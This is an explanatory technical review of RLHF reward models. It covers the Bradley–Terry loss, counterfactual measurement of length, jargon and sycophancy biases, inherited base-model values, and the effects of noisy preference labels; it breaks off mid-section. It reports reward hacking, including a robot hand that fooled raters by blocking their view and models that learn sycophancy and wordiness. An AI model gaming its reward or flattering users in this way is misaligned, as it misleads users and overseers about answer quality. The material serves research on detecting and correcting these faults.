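# Tracing reward-model failures back to preference data and rater error

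## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers ask people, called raters, to choose between pairs of answers. They fit a reward model to those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model in training is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects the actions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT. Its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

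Comparisons are practical because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or tact have no single correct version for a model to copy. But the policy then learns from a reward model, which only approximates human judgement and can be wrong. If the reward model gives high scores to flattery, padding or false confidence, the policy will learn to produce them. Whether the comparisons caused the error depends on what a comparison contains and how training uses it.

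### From one comparison to a score

A comparison has four parts: a prompt, two answers, and a label that records which answer the rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. The answer from the model Flan-T5-XXL is just "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's answer is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this holds as of its last update and advice to check a recent source because political positions change. The rater chose GPT-4's answer.

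The chosen answer is correct, but it is also longer, more polite and more hedged, and the label doesn't record why the rater chose it. A preference for accuracy would explain the choice, but so would a preference for length or caveats. Only a large set of comparisons in which these features vary separately can show which one most influences raters' choices.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors ranked several answers to each prompt, and each ranking gives a set of pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from models fine-tuned only to imitate answers written by people (supervised fine-tuning), and a smaller share came from models already trained against a reward model.

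To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score. The network turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, which has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of these features, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. In practice, training adjusts both the features and the weights $\eta$.

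What connects scores to labels is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about paired contests. It holds that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the scores under which the observed labels are most probable, and that amounts to minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

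$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, this loss is ln 2, about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. In training, a single comparison changes the score gap in proportion to the probability that the current model gives to the opposite label. That probability is 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 0.88 when it trails by 2. In this example, a label that contradicts what the model learned from the rest of the data therefore has about seven times as much effect as one that agrees with it, which is unhelpful when the contradictory label is a mistake.

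### What the loss can and cannot teach

Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers that are alike in every way but one: in each pair, one answer ends with a summary. Suppose too that the answer with the summary wins 60% of the time. If $\Delta$ is the score gap that the summary earns, the average loss is

$$-0.6\,\ln\sigma(\Delta)-0.4\,\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

This is smallest where $\sigma(\Delta)=0.6$, so $\Delta=\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If a summary won 75% of the time, $\Delta$ would be 1.10, and if it won half the time, $\Delta$ would be 0.

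The gap is 0.41 regardless of what produces the 60%. Every rater might slightly prefer summaries. Six raters in ten might always want one and the other four never. Or a fifth of the raters might pick the summary without reading, while the rest choose at random. These cases call for quite different responses, but they can't be distinguished in a dataset with one label per comparison and no record of who gave it.

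Only the differences between scores affect the predicted probabilities, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of them, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the added amount can differ between prompts without changing the predictions, as long as it depends only on the prompt. A score of 5 on a tax question and 3 on a gardening question therefore gives no reason to think the tax answer is better. An answer labeled "chosen" isn't necessarily good either, because both answers in a comparison may be wrong, in which case the label records only which was less bad (Lambert, 2025).

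Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, so the data can determine only the weights of features that differ within pairs. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the comparisons contain no information about how raters value politeness. The reward model will still score a rude answer, but that score comes from the pretrained network and accidents of fitting, not from raters' judgments.

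The loss also doesn't account for how strongly a rater preferred one answer. Some early projects had raters use an eight-point scale, from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other, but then kept only which answer won. Meta's Llama 2 team added the strength of preference back into the loss as a required margin between the two answers' scores. According to Lambert, Meta dropped this term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

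### From scores to behaviour

The trained reward model becomes the target for the policy. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers commonly optimise this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them, and shifts the policy in small steps towards high-scoring ones.

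Best-of-N uses the same scores without any further training. The model samples N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats both procedures as ways of applying optimisation pressure, or pushing towards high scores. A weaker drift penalty or a larger N increases that pressure, and enough of it can turn a gap as small as 0.41 into a large change in behaviour.

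Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry loss, but the score of an answer is $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. A bad comparison therefore affects the policy directly, and the only scores an investigator can examine are those implied by the policy's probabilities.

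Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its reward-model score without improving its answers, or while making them worse. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) recounts an experiment in which people judged, from flat images, whether a simulated robotic hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters and so was scored as one. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, and a bias towards wordiness among the usual forms.

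Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a stricter, formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call an imperfect proxy for the true reward unhackable if raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies (those that choose actions according to probabilities), an imperfect proxy is unhackable only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. It is therefore unreasonable to expect repaired data to produce a reward model that nothing can exploit. It is more useful to check whether the repair removes a particular hack at the level of optimization developers actually apply.

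### Where a fault can enter

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into those with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. Tracing a failure to its source requires finer categories. For example, if a reward model scores long answers too highly, there are at least six ways that it, or the policy trained on it, could have gone wrong.

The raters may have been careless. Casper and colleagues note that raters often earn a fixed sum per item, which rewards haste, and a hurried rater may assume the longer answer is better. Label noise means labels that differ from what the same rater would choose on careful reflection under the same instructions. A common model of label noise, described by Liu and colleagues, gives each rater a reliability $k$ and sets the probability of choosing the first answer to $\sigma\big(k\,(r_1-r_2)\big)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of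 the first and second answers. At $k=0$, the rater chooses at random. In this model, all raters share the same underlying scores and differ only in how reliably their choices reflect them.

Raters may also disagree, meaning that they choose differently because they want different things or read the task differently, without any of them making a mistake. For example, some prefer thorough answers and others brief ones, and if the first group is larger, length earns a positive score. In the notation above, the scores themselves vary from rater to rater. Liu and colleagues observe that the statistician must then decide what to estimate, such as an average over everyone or a separate score for each group. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

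A third possibility is rater bias, where most raters lean the same way and the developers did not want them to. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, describe length bias as a tendency to prefer longer answers, whatever their content, in the belief that they are more informative. The raters in the robot experiment shared a bias of this sort, since they all had the same misleading view. Bias and carelessness can overlap, because hurried people tend to take the same shortcuts, and Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across raters. The practical test is to have raters look again with more time, because careless raters will change their labels while biased ones will repeat them. Lambert adds that developers often don't think to cover biases such as sycophancy in the instructions. He cites an April 2025 update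 to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model warmly endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet, and he argues that comparisons which overweight support relative to accuracy can reinforce such behaviour. That mechanism is plausible, but it does not by itself establish what went wrong in that update.

A reward model can be wrong even when every label is right, if the answers chosen for comparison were unrepresentative. Suppose the long answers in the dataset came mostly from a strong model and the short ones from a weak one, as in the PRISM example. Raters who cared only about accuracy would then choose the long answer most of the time, and the reward model would learn to reward length itself. The answers may also differ from those the reward model later scores. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from models that had not yet been trained against any reward model, but its reward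 model was used to train a policy away from that starting point.

Fitting the model to the comparisons can also go wrong. The network may be too limited to represent what the raters cared about, or it may learn to reward length because length is easier to detect than accuracy. It may also overfit by memorising chance patterns in the training data, which shows up as lower accuracy on comparisons held back from training. Developers usually train on each comparison only once to limit overfitting.

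Finally, optimising a policy against the reward model can push it to write answers unlike any the raters saw. The reward model may be right about the modest differences in length that raters compared but quite wrong about an answer ten times as long. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason for the drift penalty, which keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. Lambert distinguishes this failure from overfitting, in which performance on new examples of the same task gets worse. In over-optimisation, the policy does get better at earning score, but the score no longer reflects what people want.

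Label noise, disagreement and rater bias are properties of the labels, but relabelling cannot fix problems that come from the selection of answers, the fitting or the optimisation. Label problems also differ in their remedies. A slower second reading catches careless mistakes but reproduces a shared bias, and where raters want different things there is no correct label to restore. An investigator who finds that a reward model favours long answers therefore has to work out which of these causes is responsible, and there may be several, before changing any data. Lambert considers it an open research question which kinds of error produce which of the familiar failures.

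## Measuring the wrong preference and checking whether the data could have taught it

Most investigations start when someone reads a batch of high-scoring answers and notices that they are long or full of bullet points. To test that suspicion, the investigator has to pick one feature, measure how much the reward model favours it, and measure how much people favour it when the answers are otherwise the same. Searching the preference data for a cause makes sense only after that, because the bias may not exist, or people may share it.

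### Why average scores mislead

The obvious measurement is to sort a set of answers into long and short, average the reward model's scores in each group, and subtract:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} r(x_i,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} r(x_i,y_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups. Long answers also tend to be more complete, so a reward model that responded only to completeness would still show a large difference. Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because length and completeness would be correlated in the larger sample too.

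The investigator really wants to know how the score would change if the same answer were longer and nothing else about it differed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, express this as an average treatment effect, a standard quantity in causal inference:

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1))-r(x,y(0))\big]$$

The two versions of the answer, $y(1)$ with the feature and $y(0)$ without it, form a counterfactual pair. Datasets normally contain only one of them, so a language model has to write the other when there are many answers. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, telling it, for example, to make a film review negative and change nothing else. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

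### Rewriting the answer twice

GPT-4o also made changes it was not asked to make, such as correcting typos. An investigator who compares the original with the rewrite will therefore count the effect of the corrected spelling as an effect of the feature.

The solution in RATE is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the feature to its original state, and then to compare the two machine-written versions with each other. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ with the feature set to $w$. For an answer that originally had the feature, the estimated effect is

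$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

and for an answer that lacked it,

$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so its habits should affect both scores and cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these, beginning "It wsa great", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", then rewrote that version to begin with "It". Both rewrites had correct spelling and scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the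 naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof that the method is unbiased needs two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's effect without interacting with it. Typo correction easily meets the first assumption, but changing length may not, because a model that lengthens an answer is likely to add facts and a model that shortens one is likely to drop them. Completeness then changes along with length, and the second rewrite doesn't cancel that change. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample pair in which this happens. The short answer is one sentence on the benefits of exercise. The long one is wordier, but it also names jogging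 and cycling and recommends at least 30 minutes a day, so someone who chose it might have wanted the detail rather than the length.

Even so, the correction changes the results for real reward models. Reber and colleagues tested several that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and found much smaller effects of length with double rewriting than with the naive method. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also examined a reward model that the company NCSOFT designed to remove length bias and other faults found in an earlier model. It had improved less than the naive figures implied, and may have started to penalise complexity. Investigators also shouldn't assume the direction of a bias, since Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several newer reward models penalise length.

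### Skew and miscalibration

An average effect in score points is hard to compare with human judgement, because people don't give answers scores on the same scale. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore count choices. They build counterfactual pairs by double rewriting and define the skew for a feature as the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model prefers that version in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ record the majority choice of the human raters in the same way. Then

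$$\text{Skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-h_i|$$

Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the majority of raters disagree. (The word has a different meaning in forecasting, where it concerns whether stated probabilities match frequencies.)

Suppose there are ten pairs, each with a longer and a shorter version of an answer. The reward model prefers the longer version in six and people prefer it in three, so the skew is 60% and the human rate is 30%. If the three pairs where people prefer the longer version are among the reward model's six, the two disagree on three pairs and miscalibration is 30%. If those three are all among the other four, the two disagree on nine pairs and miscalibration is 90%. Even if the reward model and the raters each chose the longer version half the time, they could disagree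 on every pair.

The benchmark for skew is the human rate on the same pairs, because people may have good reasons to prefer a list to a paragraph. There is therefore no reason to want a skew of 50%, let alone zero.

### Five features and four reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured five features: length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. They used 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare models' answers. For sycophancy, they generated questions that contain an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair of answers. The four reward models, two built on Google's Gemma 2 and two on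 Meta's Llama 3 family, had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 77,000 comparisons.

Across the five features, the reward models chose the version with more of the feature over 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The results varied widely between features.

Structure had the highest skew, 89.5%, but was the least worrying case, because people chose the structured version about as often and miscalibration was only about 15%. For length, the reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%. The reward models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they didn't prefer jargon overall, but people chose it in only 20.9%, and miscalibration was over 50%. Two judges who chose independently at those rates would disagree on about 48% of pairs, so on jargon the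 reward models matched people's choices no better than chance. Vagueness had a skew of about 61%, and its miscalibration was also above 50%.

On sycophancy, the reward models chose the more agreeable version about as often as people did, roughly 50% of the time, or slightly less often. This result doesn't support the suspicion that these reward models overvalue flattery relative to people. The reward models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, so they weren't choosing the agreeable version in the same pairs as people. The test was mild, because the rewriting instruction told GPT-4o not to be over the top and every conversation had a single turn. Three commercial language models prompted to act as judges did show the bias, choosing the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time.

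With 100 pairs, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the gaps of 26 points or more for length and jargon are unlikely to be due to chance, but the small difference for sycophancy could easily be. The human benchmark is weaker for some features than for others. After excluding ties and split votes, Bharadwaj and colleagues score each pair 1 if all three raters agreed and two-thirds if two did. The average for length was 71.9%, which implies that all three agreed on only about one pair in six. For vagueness, the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise, so they set the benchmark for a bias they had defined.

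### Looking for the preference in the comparisons

If the data taught a reward model to favour a feature, the feature should be more common among chosen answers than rejected ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked this in a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers was structured, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the answers differed in no other way, these percentages correspond to score gaps of 0.64 and 0.18. Both gaps are small, but skew depends only on which answer scores higher, so in a perfect counterfactual pair a gap of 0.18 counts as much as a gap of 5. A reward model that correctly fits mildly unbalanced labels can therefore have a skew close to 100%, and a skew well above 65.5% does not by itself indicate bad fitting. This may fully explain the skew for structure.

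An overall imbalance in the training labels doesn't explain the reward models' preference for length. People chose the longer version in only a third of the counterfactual pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues report a similar correlation between length and choice in the training sample. So the training labels don't appear to have favoured length overall, yet the reward models did. Raters might still have preferred longer responses in some kinds of comparison and shorter ones in others, and a reward model might have generalised from the first kind. A simple count would miss this.

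For each of the five features, the researchers also correlated the difference in that feature between the two answers in a counterfactual pair with which answer the judge preferred. The correlation averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so on average, adding more of these features slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning with people and increased it with the reward model. Both judged identical pairs, so the contrast can't come from differences in the answers they saw. It is good evidence that the reward model relied on the features more than people did.

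It is not evidence that the Skywork comparisons caused this. The 65.5% for structure may partly reflect that structured answers were better, and a reward model can favour a feature for reasons unrelated to its labels.

Models chose most of the preferred answers in the Skywork data, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human-chosen. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that the reward model ArmoRM labelled 59,539 of the original 81,973 comparisons and GPT-4 labelled 8,504. The remaining 13,930, or 17%, were based on human judgements, but a rule turned those judgements into preferences, for example by preferring a refusal to any answer that complied with a harmful request. The version that Bharadwaj and colleagues used omits about 5,000 of the original comparisons, from one of the sets that ArmoRM labelled, because their prompts overlapped with RewardBench.

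If the Skywork labels favour lists, that preference probably comes largely from ArmoRM, so an investigator looking for the raters responsible would have to examine ArmoRM's own training data. The Skywork team noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models, and suspected a rating bias. The team subtracted a small constant from the smaller model's scores, which changed which comparisons it kept but not how they were labelled.

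The reward models had also learned from data outside Skywork. The two smallest belong to the GRM series, and a model card from its developer, Ray2333, shows that an earlier version of the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on a different collection, preference_700K. An audit limited to Skywork would miss anything the models learned from other data.

### Separating the comparisons from the base model

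To show causation rather than just correlation, an investigator has to change one thing at a time and measure the preference again. They can use the same counterfactual pairs each time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Comparisons and training settings | The preference depends partly on the pretrained model |
| The comparisons | Base model and training settings | The preference depends partly on the data |
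| The judge, from reward model to people | The counterfactual pairs | The reward model departs from what people prefer |

Two training runs on identical data can also differ somewhat by chance, so each condition needs several runs with different random seeds.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the comparison with people. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the base model and the preference comparisons, but they studied a different kind of preference. They gave reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored single words as answers. They compared how highly each model ranked words from two categories that psychologists use: agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

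The first test used ten public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and 54 versions of the prompt. The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did and communion words lower. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. When the prompt asked for the worst thing instead, the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just word frequency.

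Public reward models differ in both their training data and their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, Bradley–Terry loss and settings for both. With Skywork as the data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training and narrowed over the first four snapshots, taken every 1,000 steps. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

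They then switched to comparisons from a separate collection called Unified Feedback, using between 13,000 and 106,000 of them. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even the largest dataset left a gap between Llama and a third base model, Qwen 2.5 3B, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. There was also a striking gap between the Llama and Gemma versions of the GRM reward models, which were trained on over 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

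The difference was already there before any preference training. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the original language models gave to the same words, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the pretrained models underneath. In all 21 pairings of the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they studied, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. Auditing the labels would not explain why one reward model favours "Freedom" and the other "Love", because both learned from the same labels.

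The experiment does not establish that length bias or sycophancy also comes from the base model. It tested one-word answers about values, on small models trained with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added weights and may leave more of the base model intact than full training would. Values may also be unusually easy to inherit. Over a third of the original Skywork comparisons concern mathematics, and few are likely to set love against freedom, so the labels provide little signal for changing whatever the base model already favours. Answers differ in length in almost every comparison, so the labels could much more easily correct an inherited length preference or create a new one.

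Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models from both families, but the headline figures average over all four, so they can't show whether the Llama and Gemma versions responded differently to length or jargon. The researchers then trained the reward models further on comparisons that penalise each feature, and skew fell. This shows that data can reduce the preference, but the preference would probably have fallen whether it came from Skywork, earlier comparisons or pretraining.

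## Wrong labels: how many there are and what they do to a reward model

An investigator who reads through the comparisons will find labels that look plainly wrong. Some wrong labels train a reward model to score the wrong things higher, while others only shrink the margin by which it scores the right things higher. The effect depends mostly on whether the errors consistently favour one kind of response. A dataset with many random errors can be safer to train on than one with fewer but consistent errors.

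### Estimating the error rate

Datasets record what a rater chose, not what the rater would have chosen on careful reflection, so researchers have to infer the error rate. Each method of inferring it defines error slightly differently.

The most direct way to estimate how many labels are wrong is to have experts, or the original raters with more time, relabel a random sample. The share of labels that change is the estimate. If 20% change in a sample of 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. A changed label doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake, because an expert may have different preferences from the original rater.

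Investigators can also show a rater the same comparison twice. If the rater errs at rate $e$, independently each time, the two labels match with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. A mismatch rate of 18%, for example, corresponds to an error rate of 10%. This method misses any mistake that the rater makes both times, such as believing a confidently stated falsehood. It also treats random choices between equally good answers as errors.

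A cheaper check compares the labels with the choices of a strong language model, but it counts some of the model's mistakes as label errors. If raters are wrong 10% of the time and the model 15% of the time, independently, they disagree on 22% of comparisons. A dataset with a true error rate of 10% could therefore have a published error rate of 10%, 18% or 22%, depending on the method.

### The 39% figure for HH-RLHF

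HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that nearly 39% of its labels are noisy. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source library for finding labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, on five datasets.

| Dataset | What the label records | Share flagged |
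|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, 0 to 3 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's overall score, 1 to 10 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Which of two answers a rater preferred | 38.97% |
| SHP | Which of two Reddit comments did better in votes | 47.77% |

The first three datasets score each answer separately, while the last two only record which of two texts was preferred. That difference may explain much of the gap. Cleanlab processed 321,600 HH-RLHF items, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in the training set, and Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from one labelled answer at a time. So Cleanlab probably classified each answer as "chosen" or "rejected" without the other answer in its pair.

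This would produce flags even if every label were right. Suppose answers vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, pairs form at random, and raters always choose the better answer. An answer of quality 0.7 then wins 70% of its comparisons. A classifier that is given only one answer does best by predicting "chosen" above 0.5 and "rejected" below it, and its prediction will still contradict the label for a quarter of all answers. Cleanlab flags only stronger conflicts, so it would flag fewer than a quarter, but all of those flags would be false.

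Someone rechecking a comparison reads both answers and counts the label as wrong only if the other answer should have won. Pan and colleagues report no such check, so their 39% is not an estimate of how many HH-RLHF labels a careful reader would change. If chance had reversed 39% of the labels, no reward model could match more than 61% of held-out labels on average, so a model that did better would show that 39% is not the rate of random error.

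The low figures also call for caution because Cleanlab flags labels that break a pattern, and a bias that all raters share is itself a pattern. If GPT-4 consistently overrated long answers in UltraFeedback, a classifier would learn to predict those labels and Cleanlab would not flag them.

### What random flips do

Suppose that people would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $P$ on careful reflection, and that each label has the same chance $e$ of being reversed. A label in favour of A is then either a correct record of a preference for A or a reversed record of a preference for B:

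$$Q=(1-e)P+e(1-P)=e+(1-2e)P$$

If the true preference for answer A is 80% and 20% of labels are flipped, the share of labels favoring A, $Q$, is $0.2+0.6\times0.8$, or 68%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between the two answers is the log-odds that A wins, so the flips reduce it from 1.39 to 0.75, and A still scores higher.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$Q-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(P-\tfrac12\right)$$

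Purely random error at a rate $e$ below one half moves every preference towards 50% without crossing it, and leaves a feature that people don't care about at exactly 50%. It therefore gives the policy no new feature to exploit. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so with enough reward-model data it selects the same answers as it would without the error. For small preferences, the error multiplies all the score gaps by about $1-2e$, which affects a policy in the same way as a heavier drift penalty.

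Wrong labels mainly increase the amount of data needed. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are flipped, the signal in each comparison is multiplied by $1-2e$, so detecting a weak preference takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped and about 21 times as many at 39%.

Large gaps shrink by more than small ones, however, and this can matter under optimisation. When 20% of labels are flipped at random, no score gap can exceed $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, however clear the true preference is. Suppose people prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one 99% of the time, and an answer with a summary to one without it 60% of the time. The flips reduce the first gap from 4.60 to 1.35 and the second from 0.41 to 0.24. If scores add up, it takes 12 minor advantages like the summary to outweigh the danger without the flips, but only six with them.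 Random error therefore makes it easier for a policy to compensate for a serious fault with small embellishments, even though it doesn't reverse any single preference.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

Researchers test these effects by damaging a dataset on purpose, but "25% corruption" can mean two things. They may reverse a quarter of the labels, or they may replace a quarter with random ones. When there are only two possible labels, half of the random replacements match the original, so replacement does half as much damage. For a true preference of 80%, the results are:

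| Share corrupted | Preference if reversed | Score gap | Preference if replaced at random | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 25% | 65% | 0.62 | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 | 50% | 0 |

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some labels at random. The original labels come from raters in the HelpSteer2 dataset and run from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their reward model uses the gap between two responses' scores to predict this grade rather than only the winner. It learns the cut-off points between grades from the data. Trained from Llama 3.1 8B on clean labels, it averaged 0.843 on RewardBench. They report that performance at 25% corruption matched this baseline and that the model still learned meaningfully at up to 50%.

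If the replacement labels are spread evenly over the seven grades, three in seven reverse a given preference and one in seven turns it into a tie. Corrupting 25% of the labels would then reverse only about 11% of preferences, and corrupting 50% would reverse about 21%. So the experiment is no evidence that a reward model can work well when half its labels are wrong.

In a second test, the researchers moved labels by one grade, as a rater with a slightly different sense of "better" might do. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846. This damage was mild, because a one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Three standard losses for graded labels scored between 0.722 and 0.802 with the same data and base model and no added noise, so the choice of loss made more difference than the shifted labels. RewardBench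 checks only which of two answers scores higher, and random error tends to preserve that order. The researchers also didn't train a policy.

Pan and colleagues turned each dataset's scores into binary labels, good or bad, and flipped 20% of them. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the reward model's predictions explain. Ordinary training reached 0.087 on HelpSteer, 0.395 on UltraFeedback and 0.642 on PKU-SafeRLHF. With their own method, $R^2$ fell from 0.376 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.791 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF as the share of flipped labels rose from 5% to 20%.

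A reward model's $R^2$ can fall even if the model ranks answers just as well. For example, a model might separate good answers from bad ones perfectly but, because 20% of the labels were flipped, give them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0. If half the answers are good, its $R^2$ is 0.84. The published measures (squared error, absolute error and $R^2$) all combine this harmless compression of the probabilities with real ranking mistakes.

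### Errors that depend on the answers

Raters don't make mistakes at random. They are more likely to make them on hard questions, and when the wrong answer looks good. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, allow for this with two error rates that vary with the content. They apply them to single answers, but the same formula works for comparisons. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a true preference for A is recorded as one for B, and $\nu$ the chance of the opposite error. Then

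$$Q=(1-\mu-\nu)P+\nu$$

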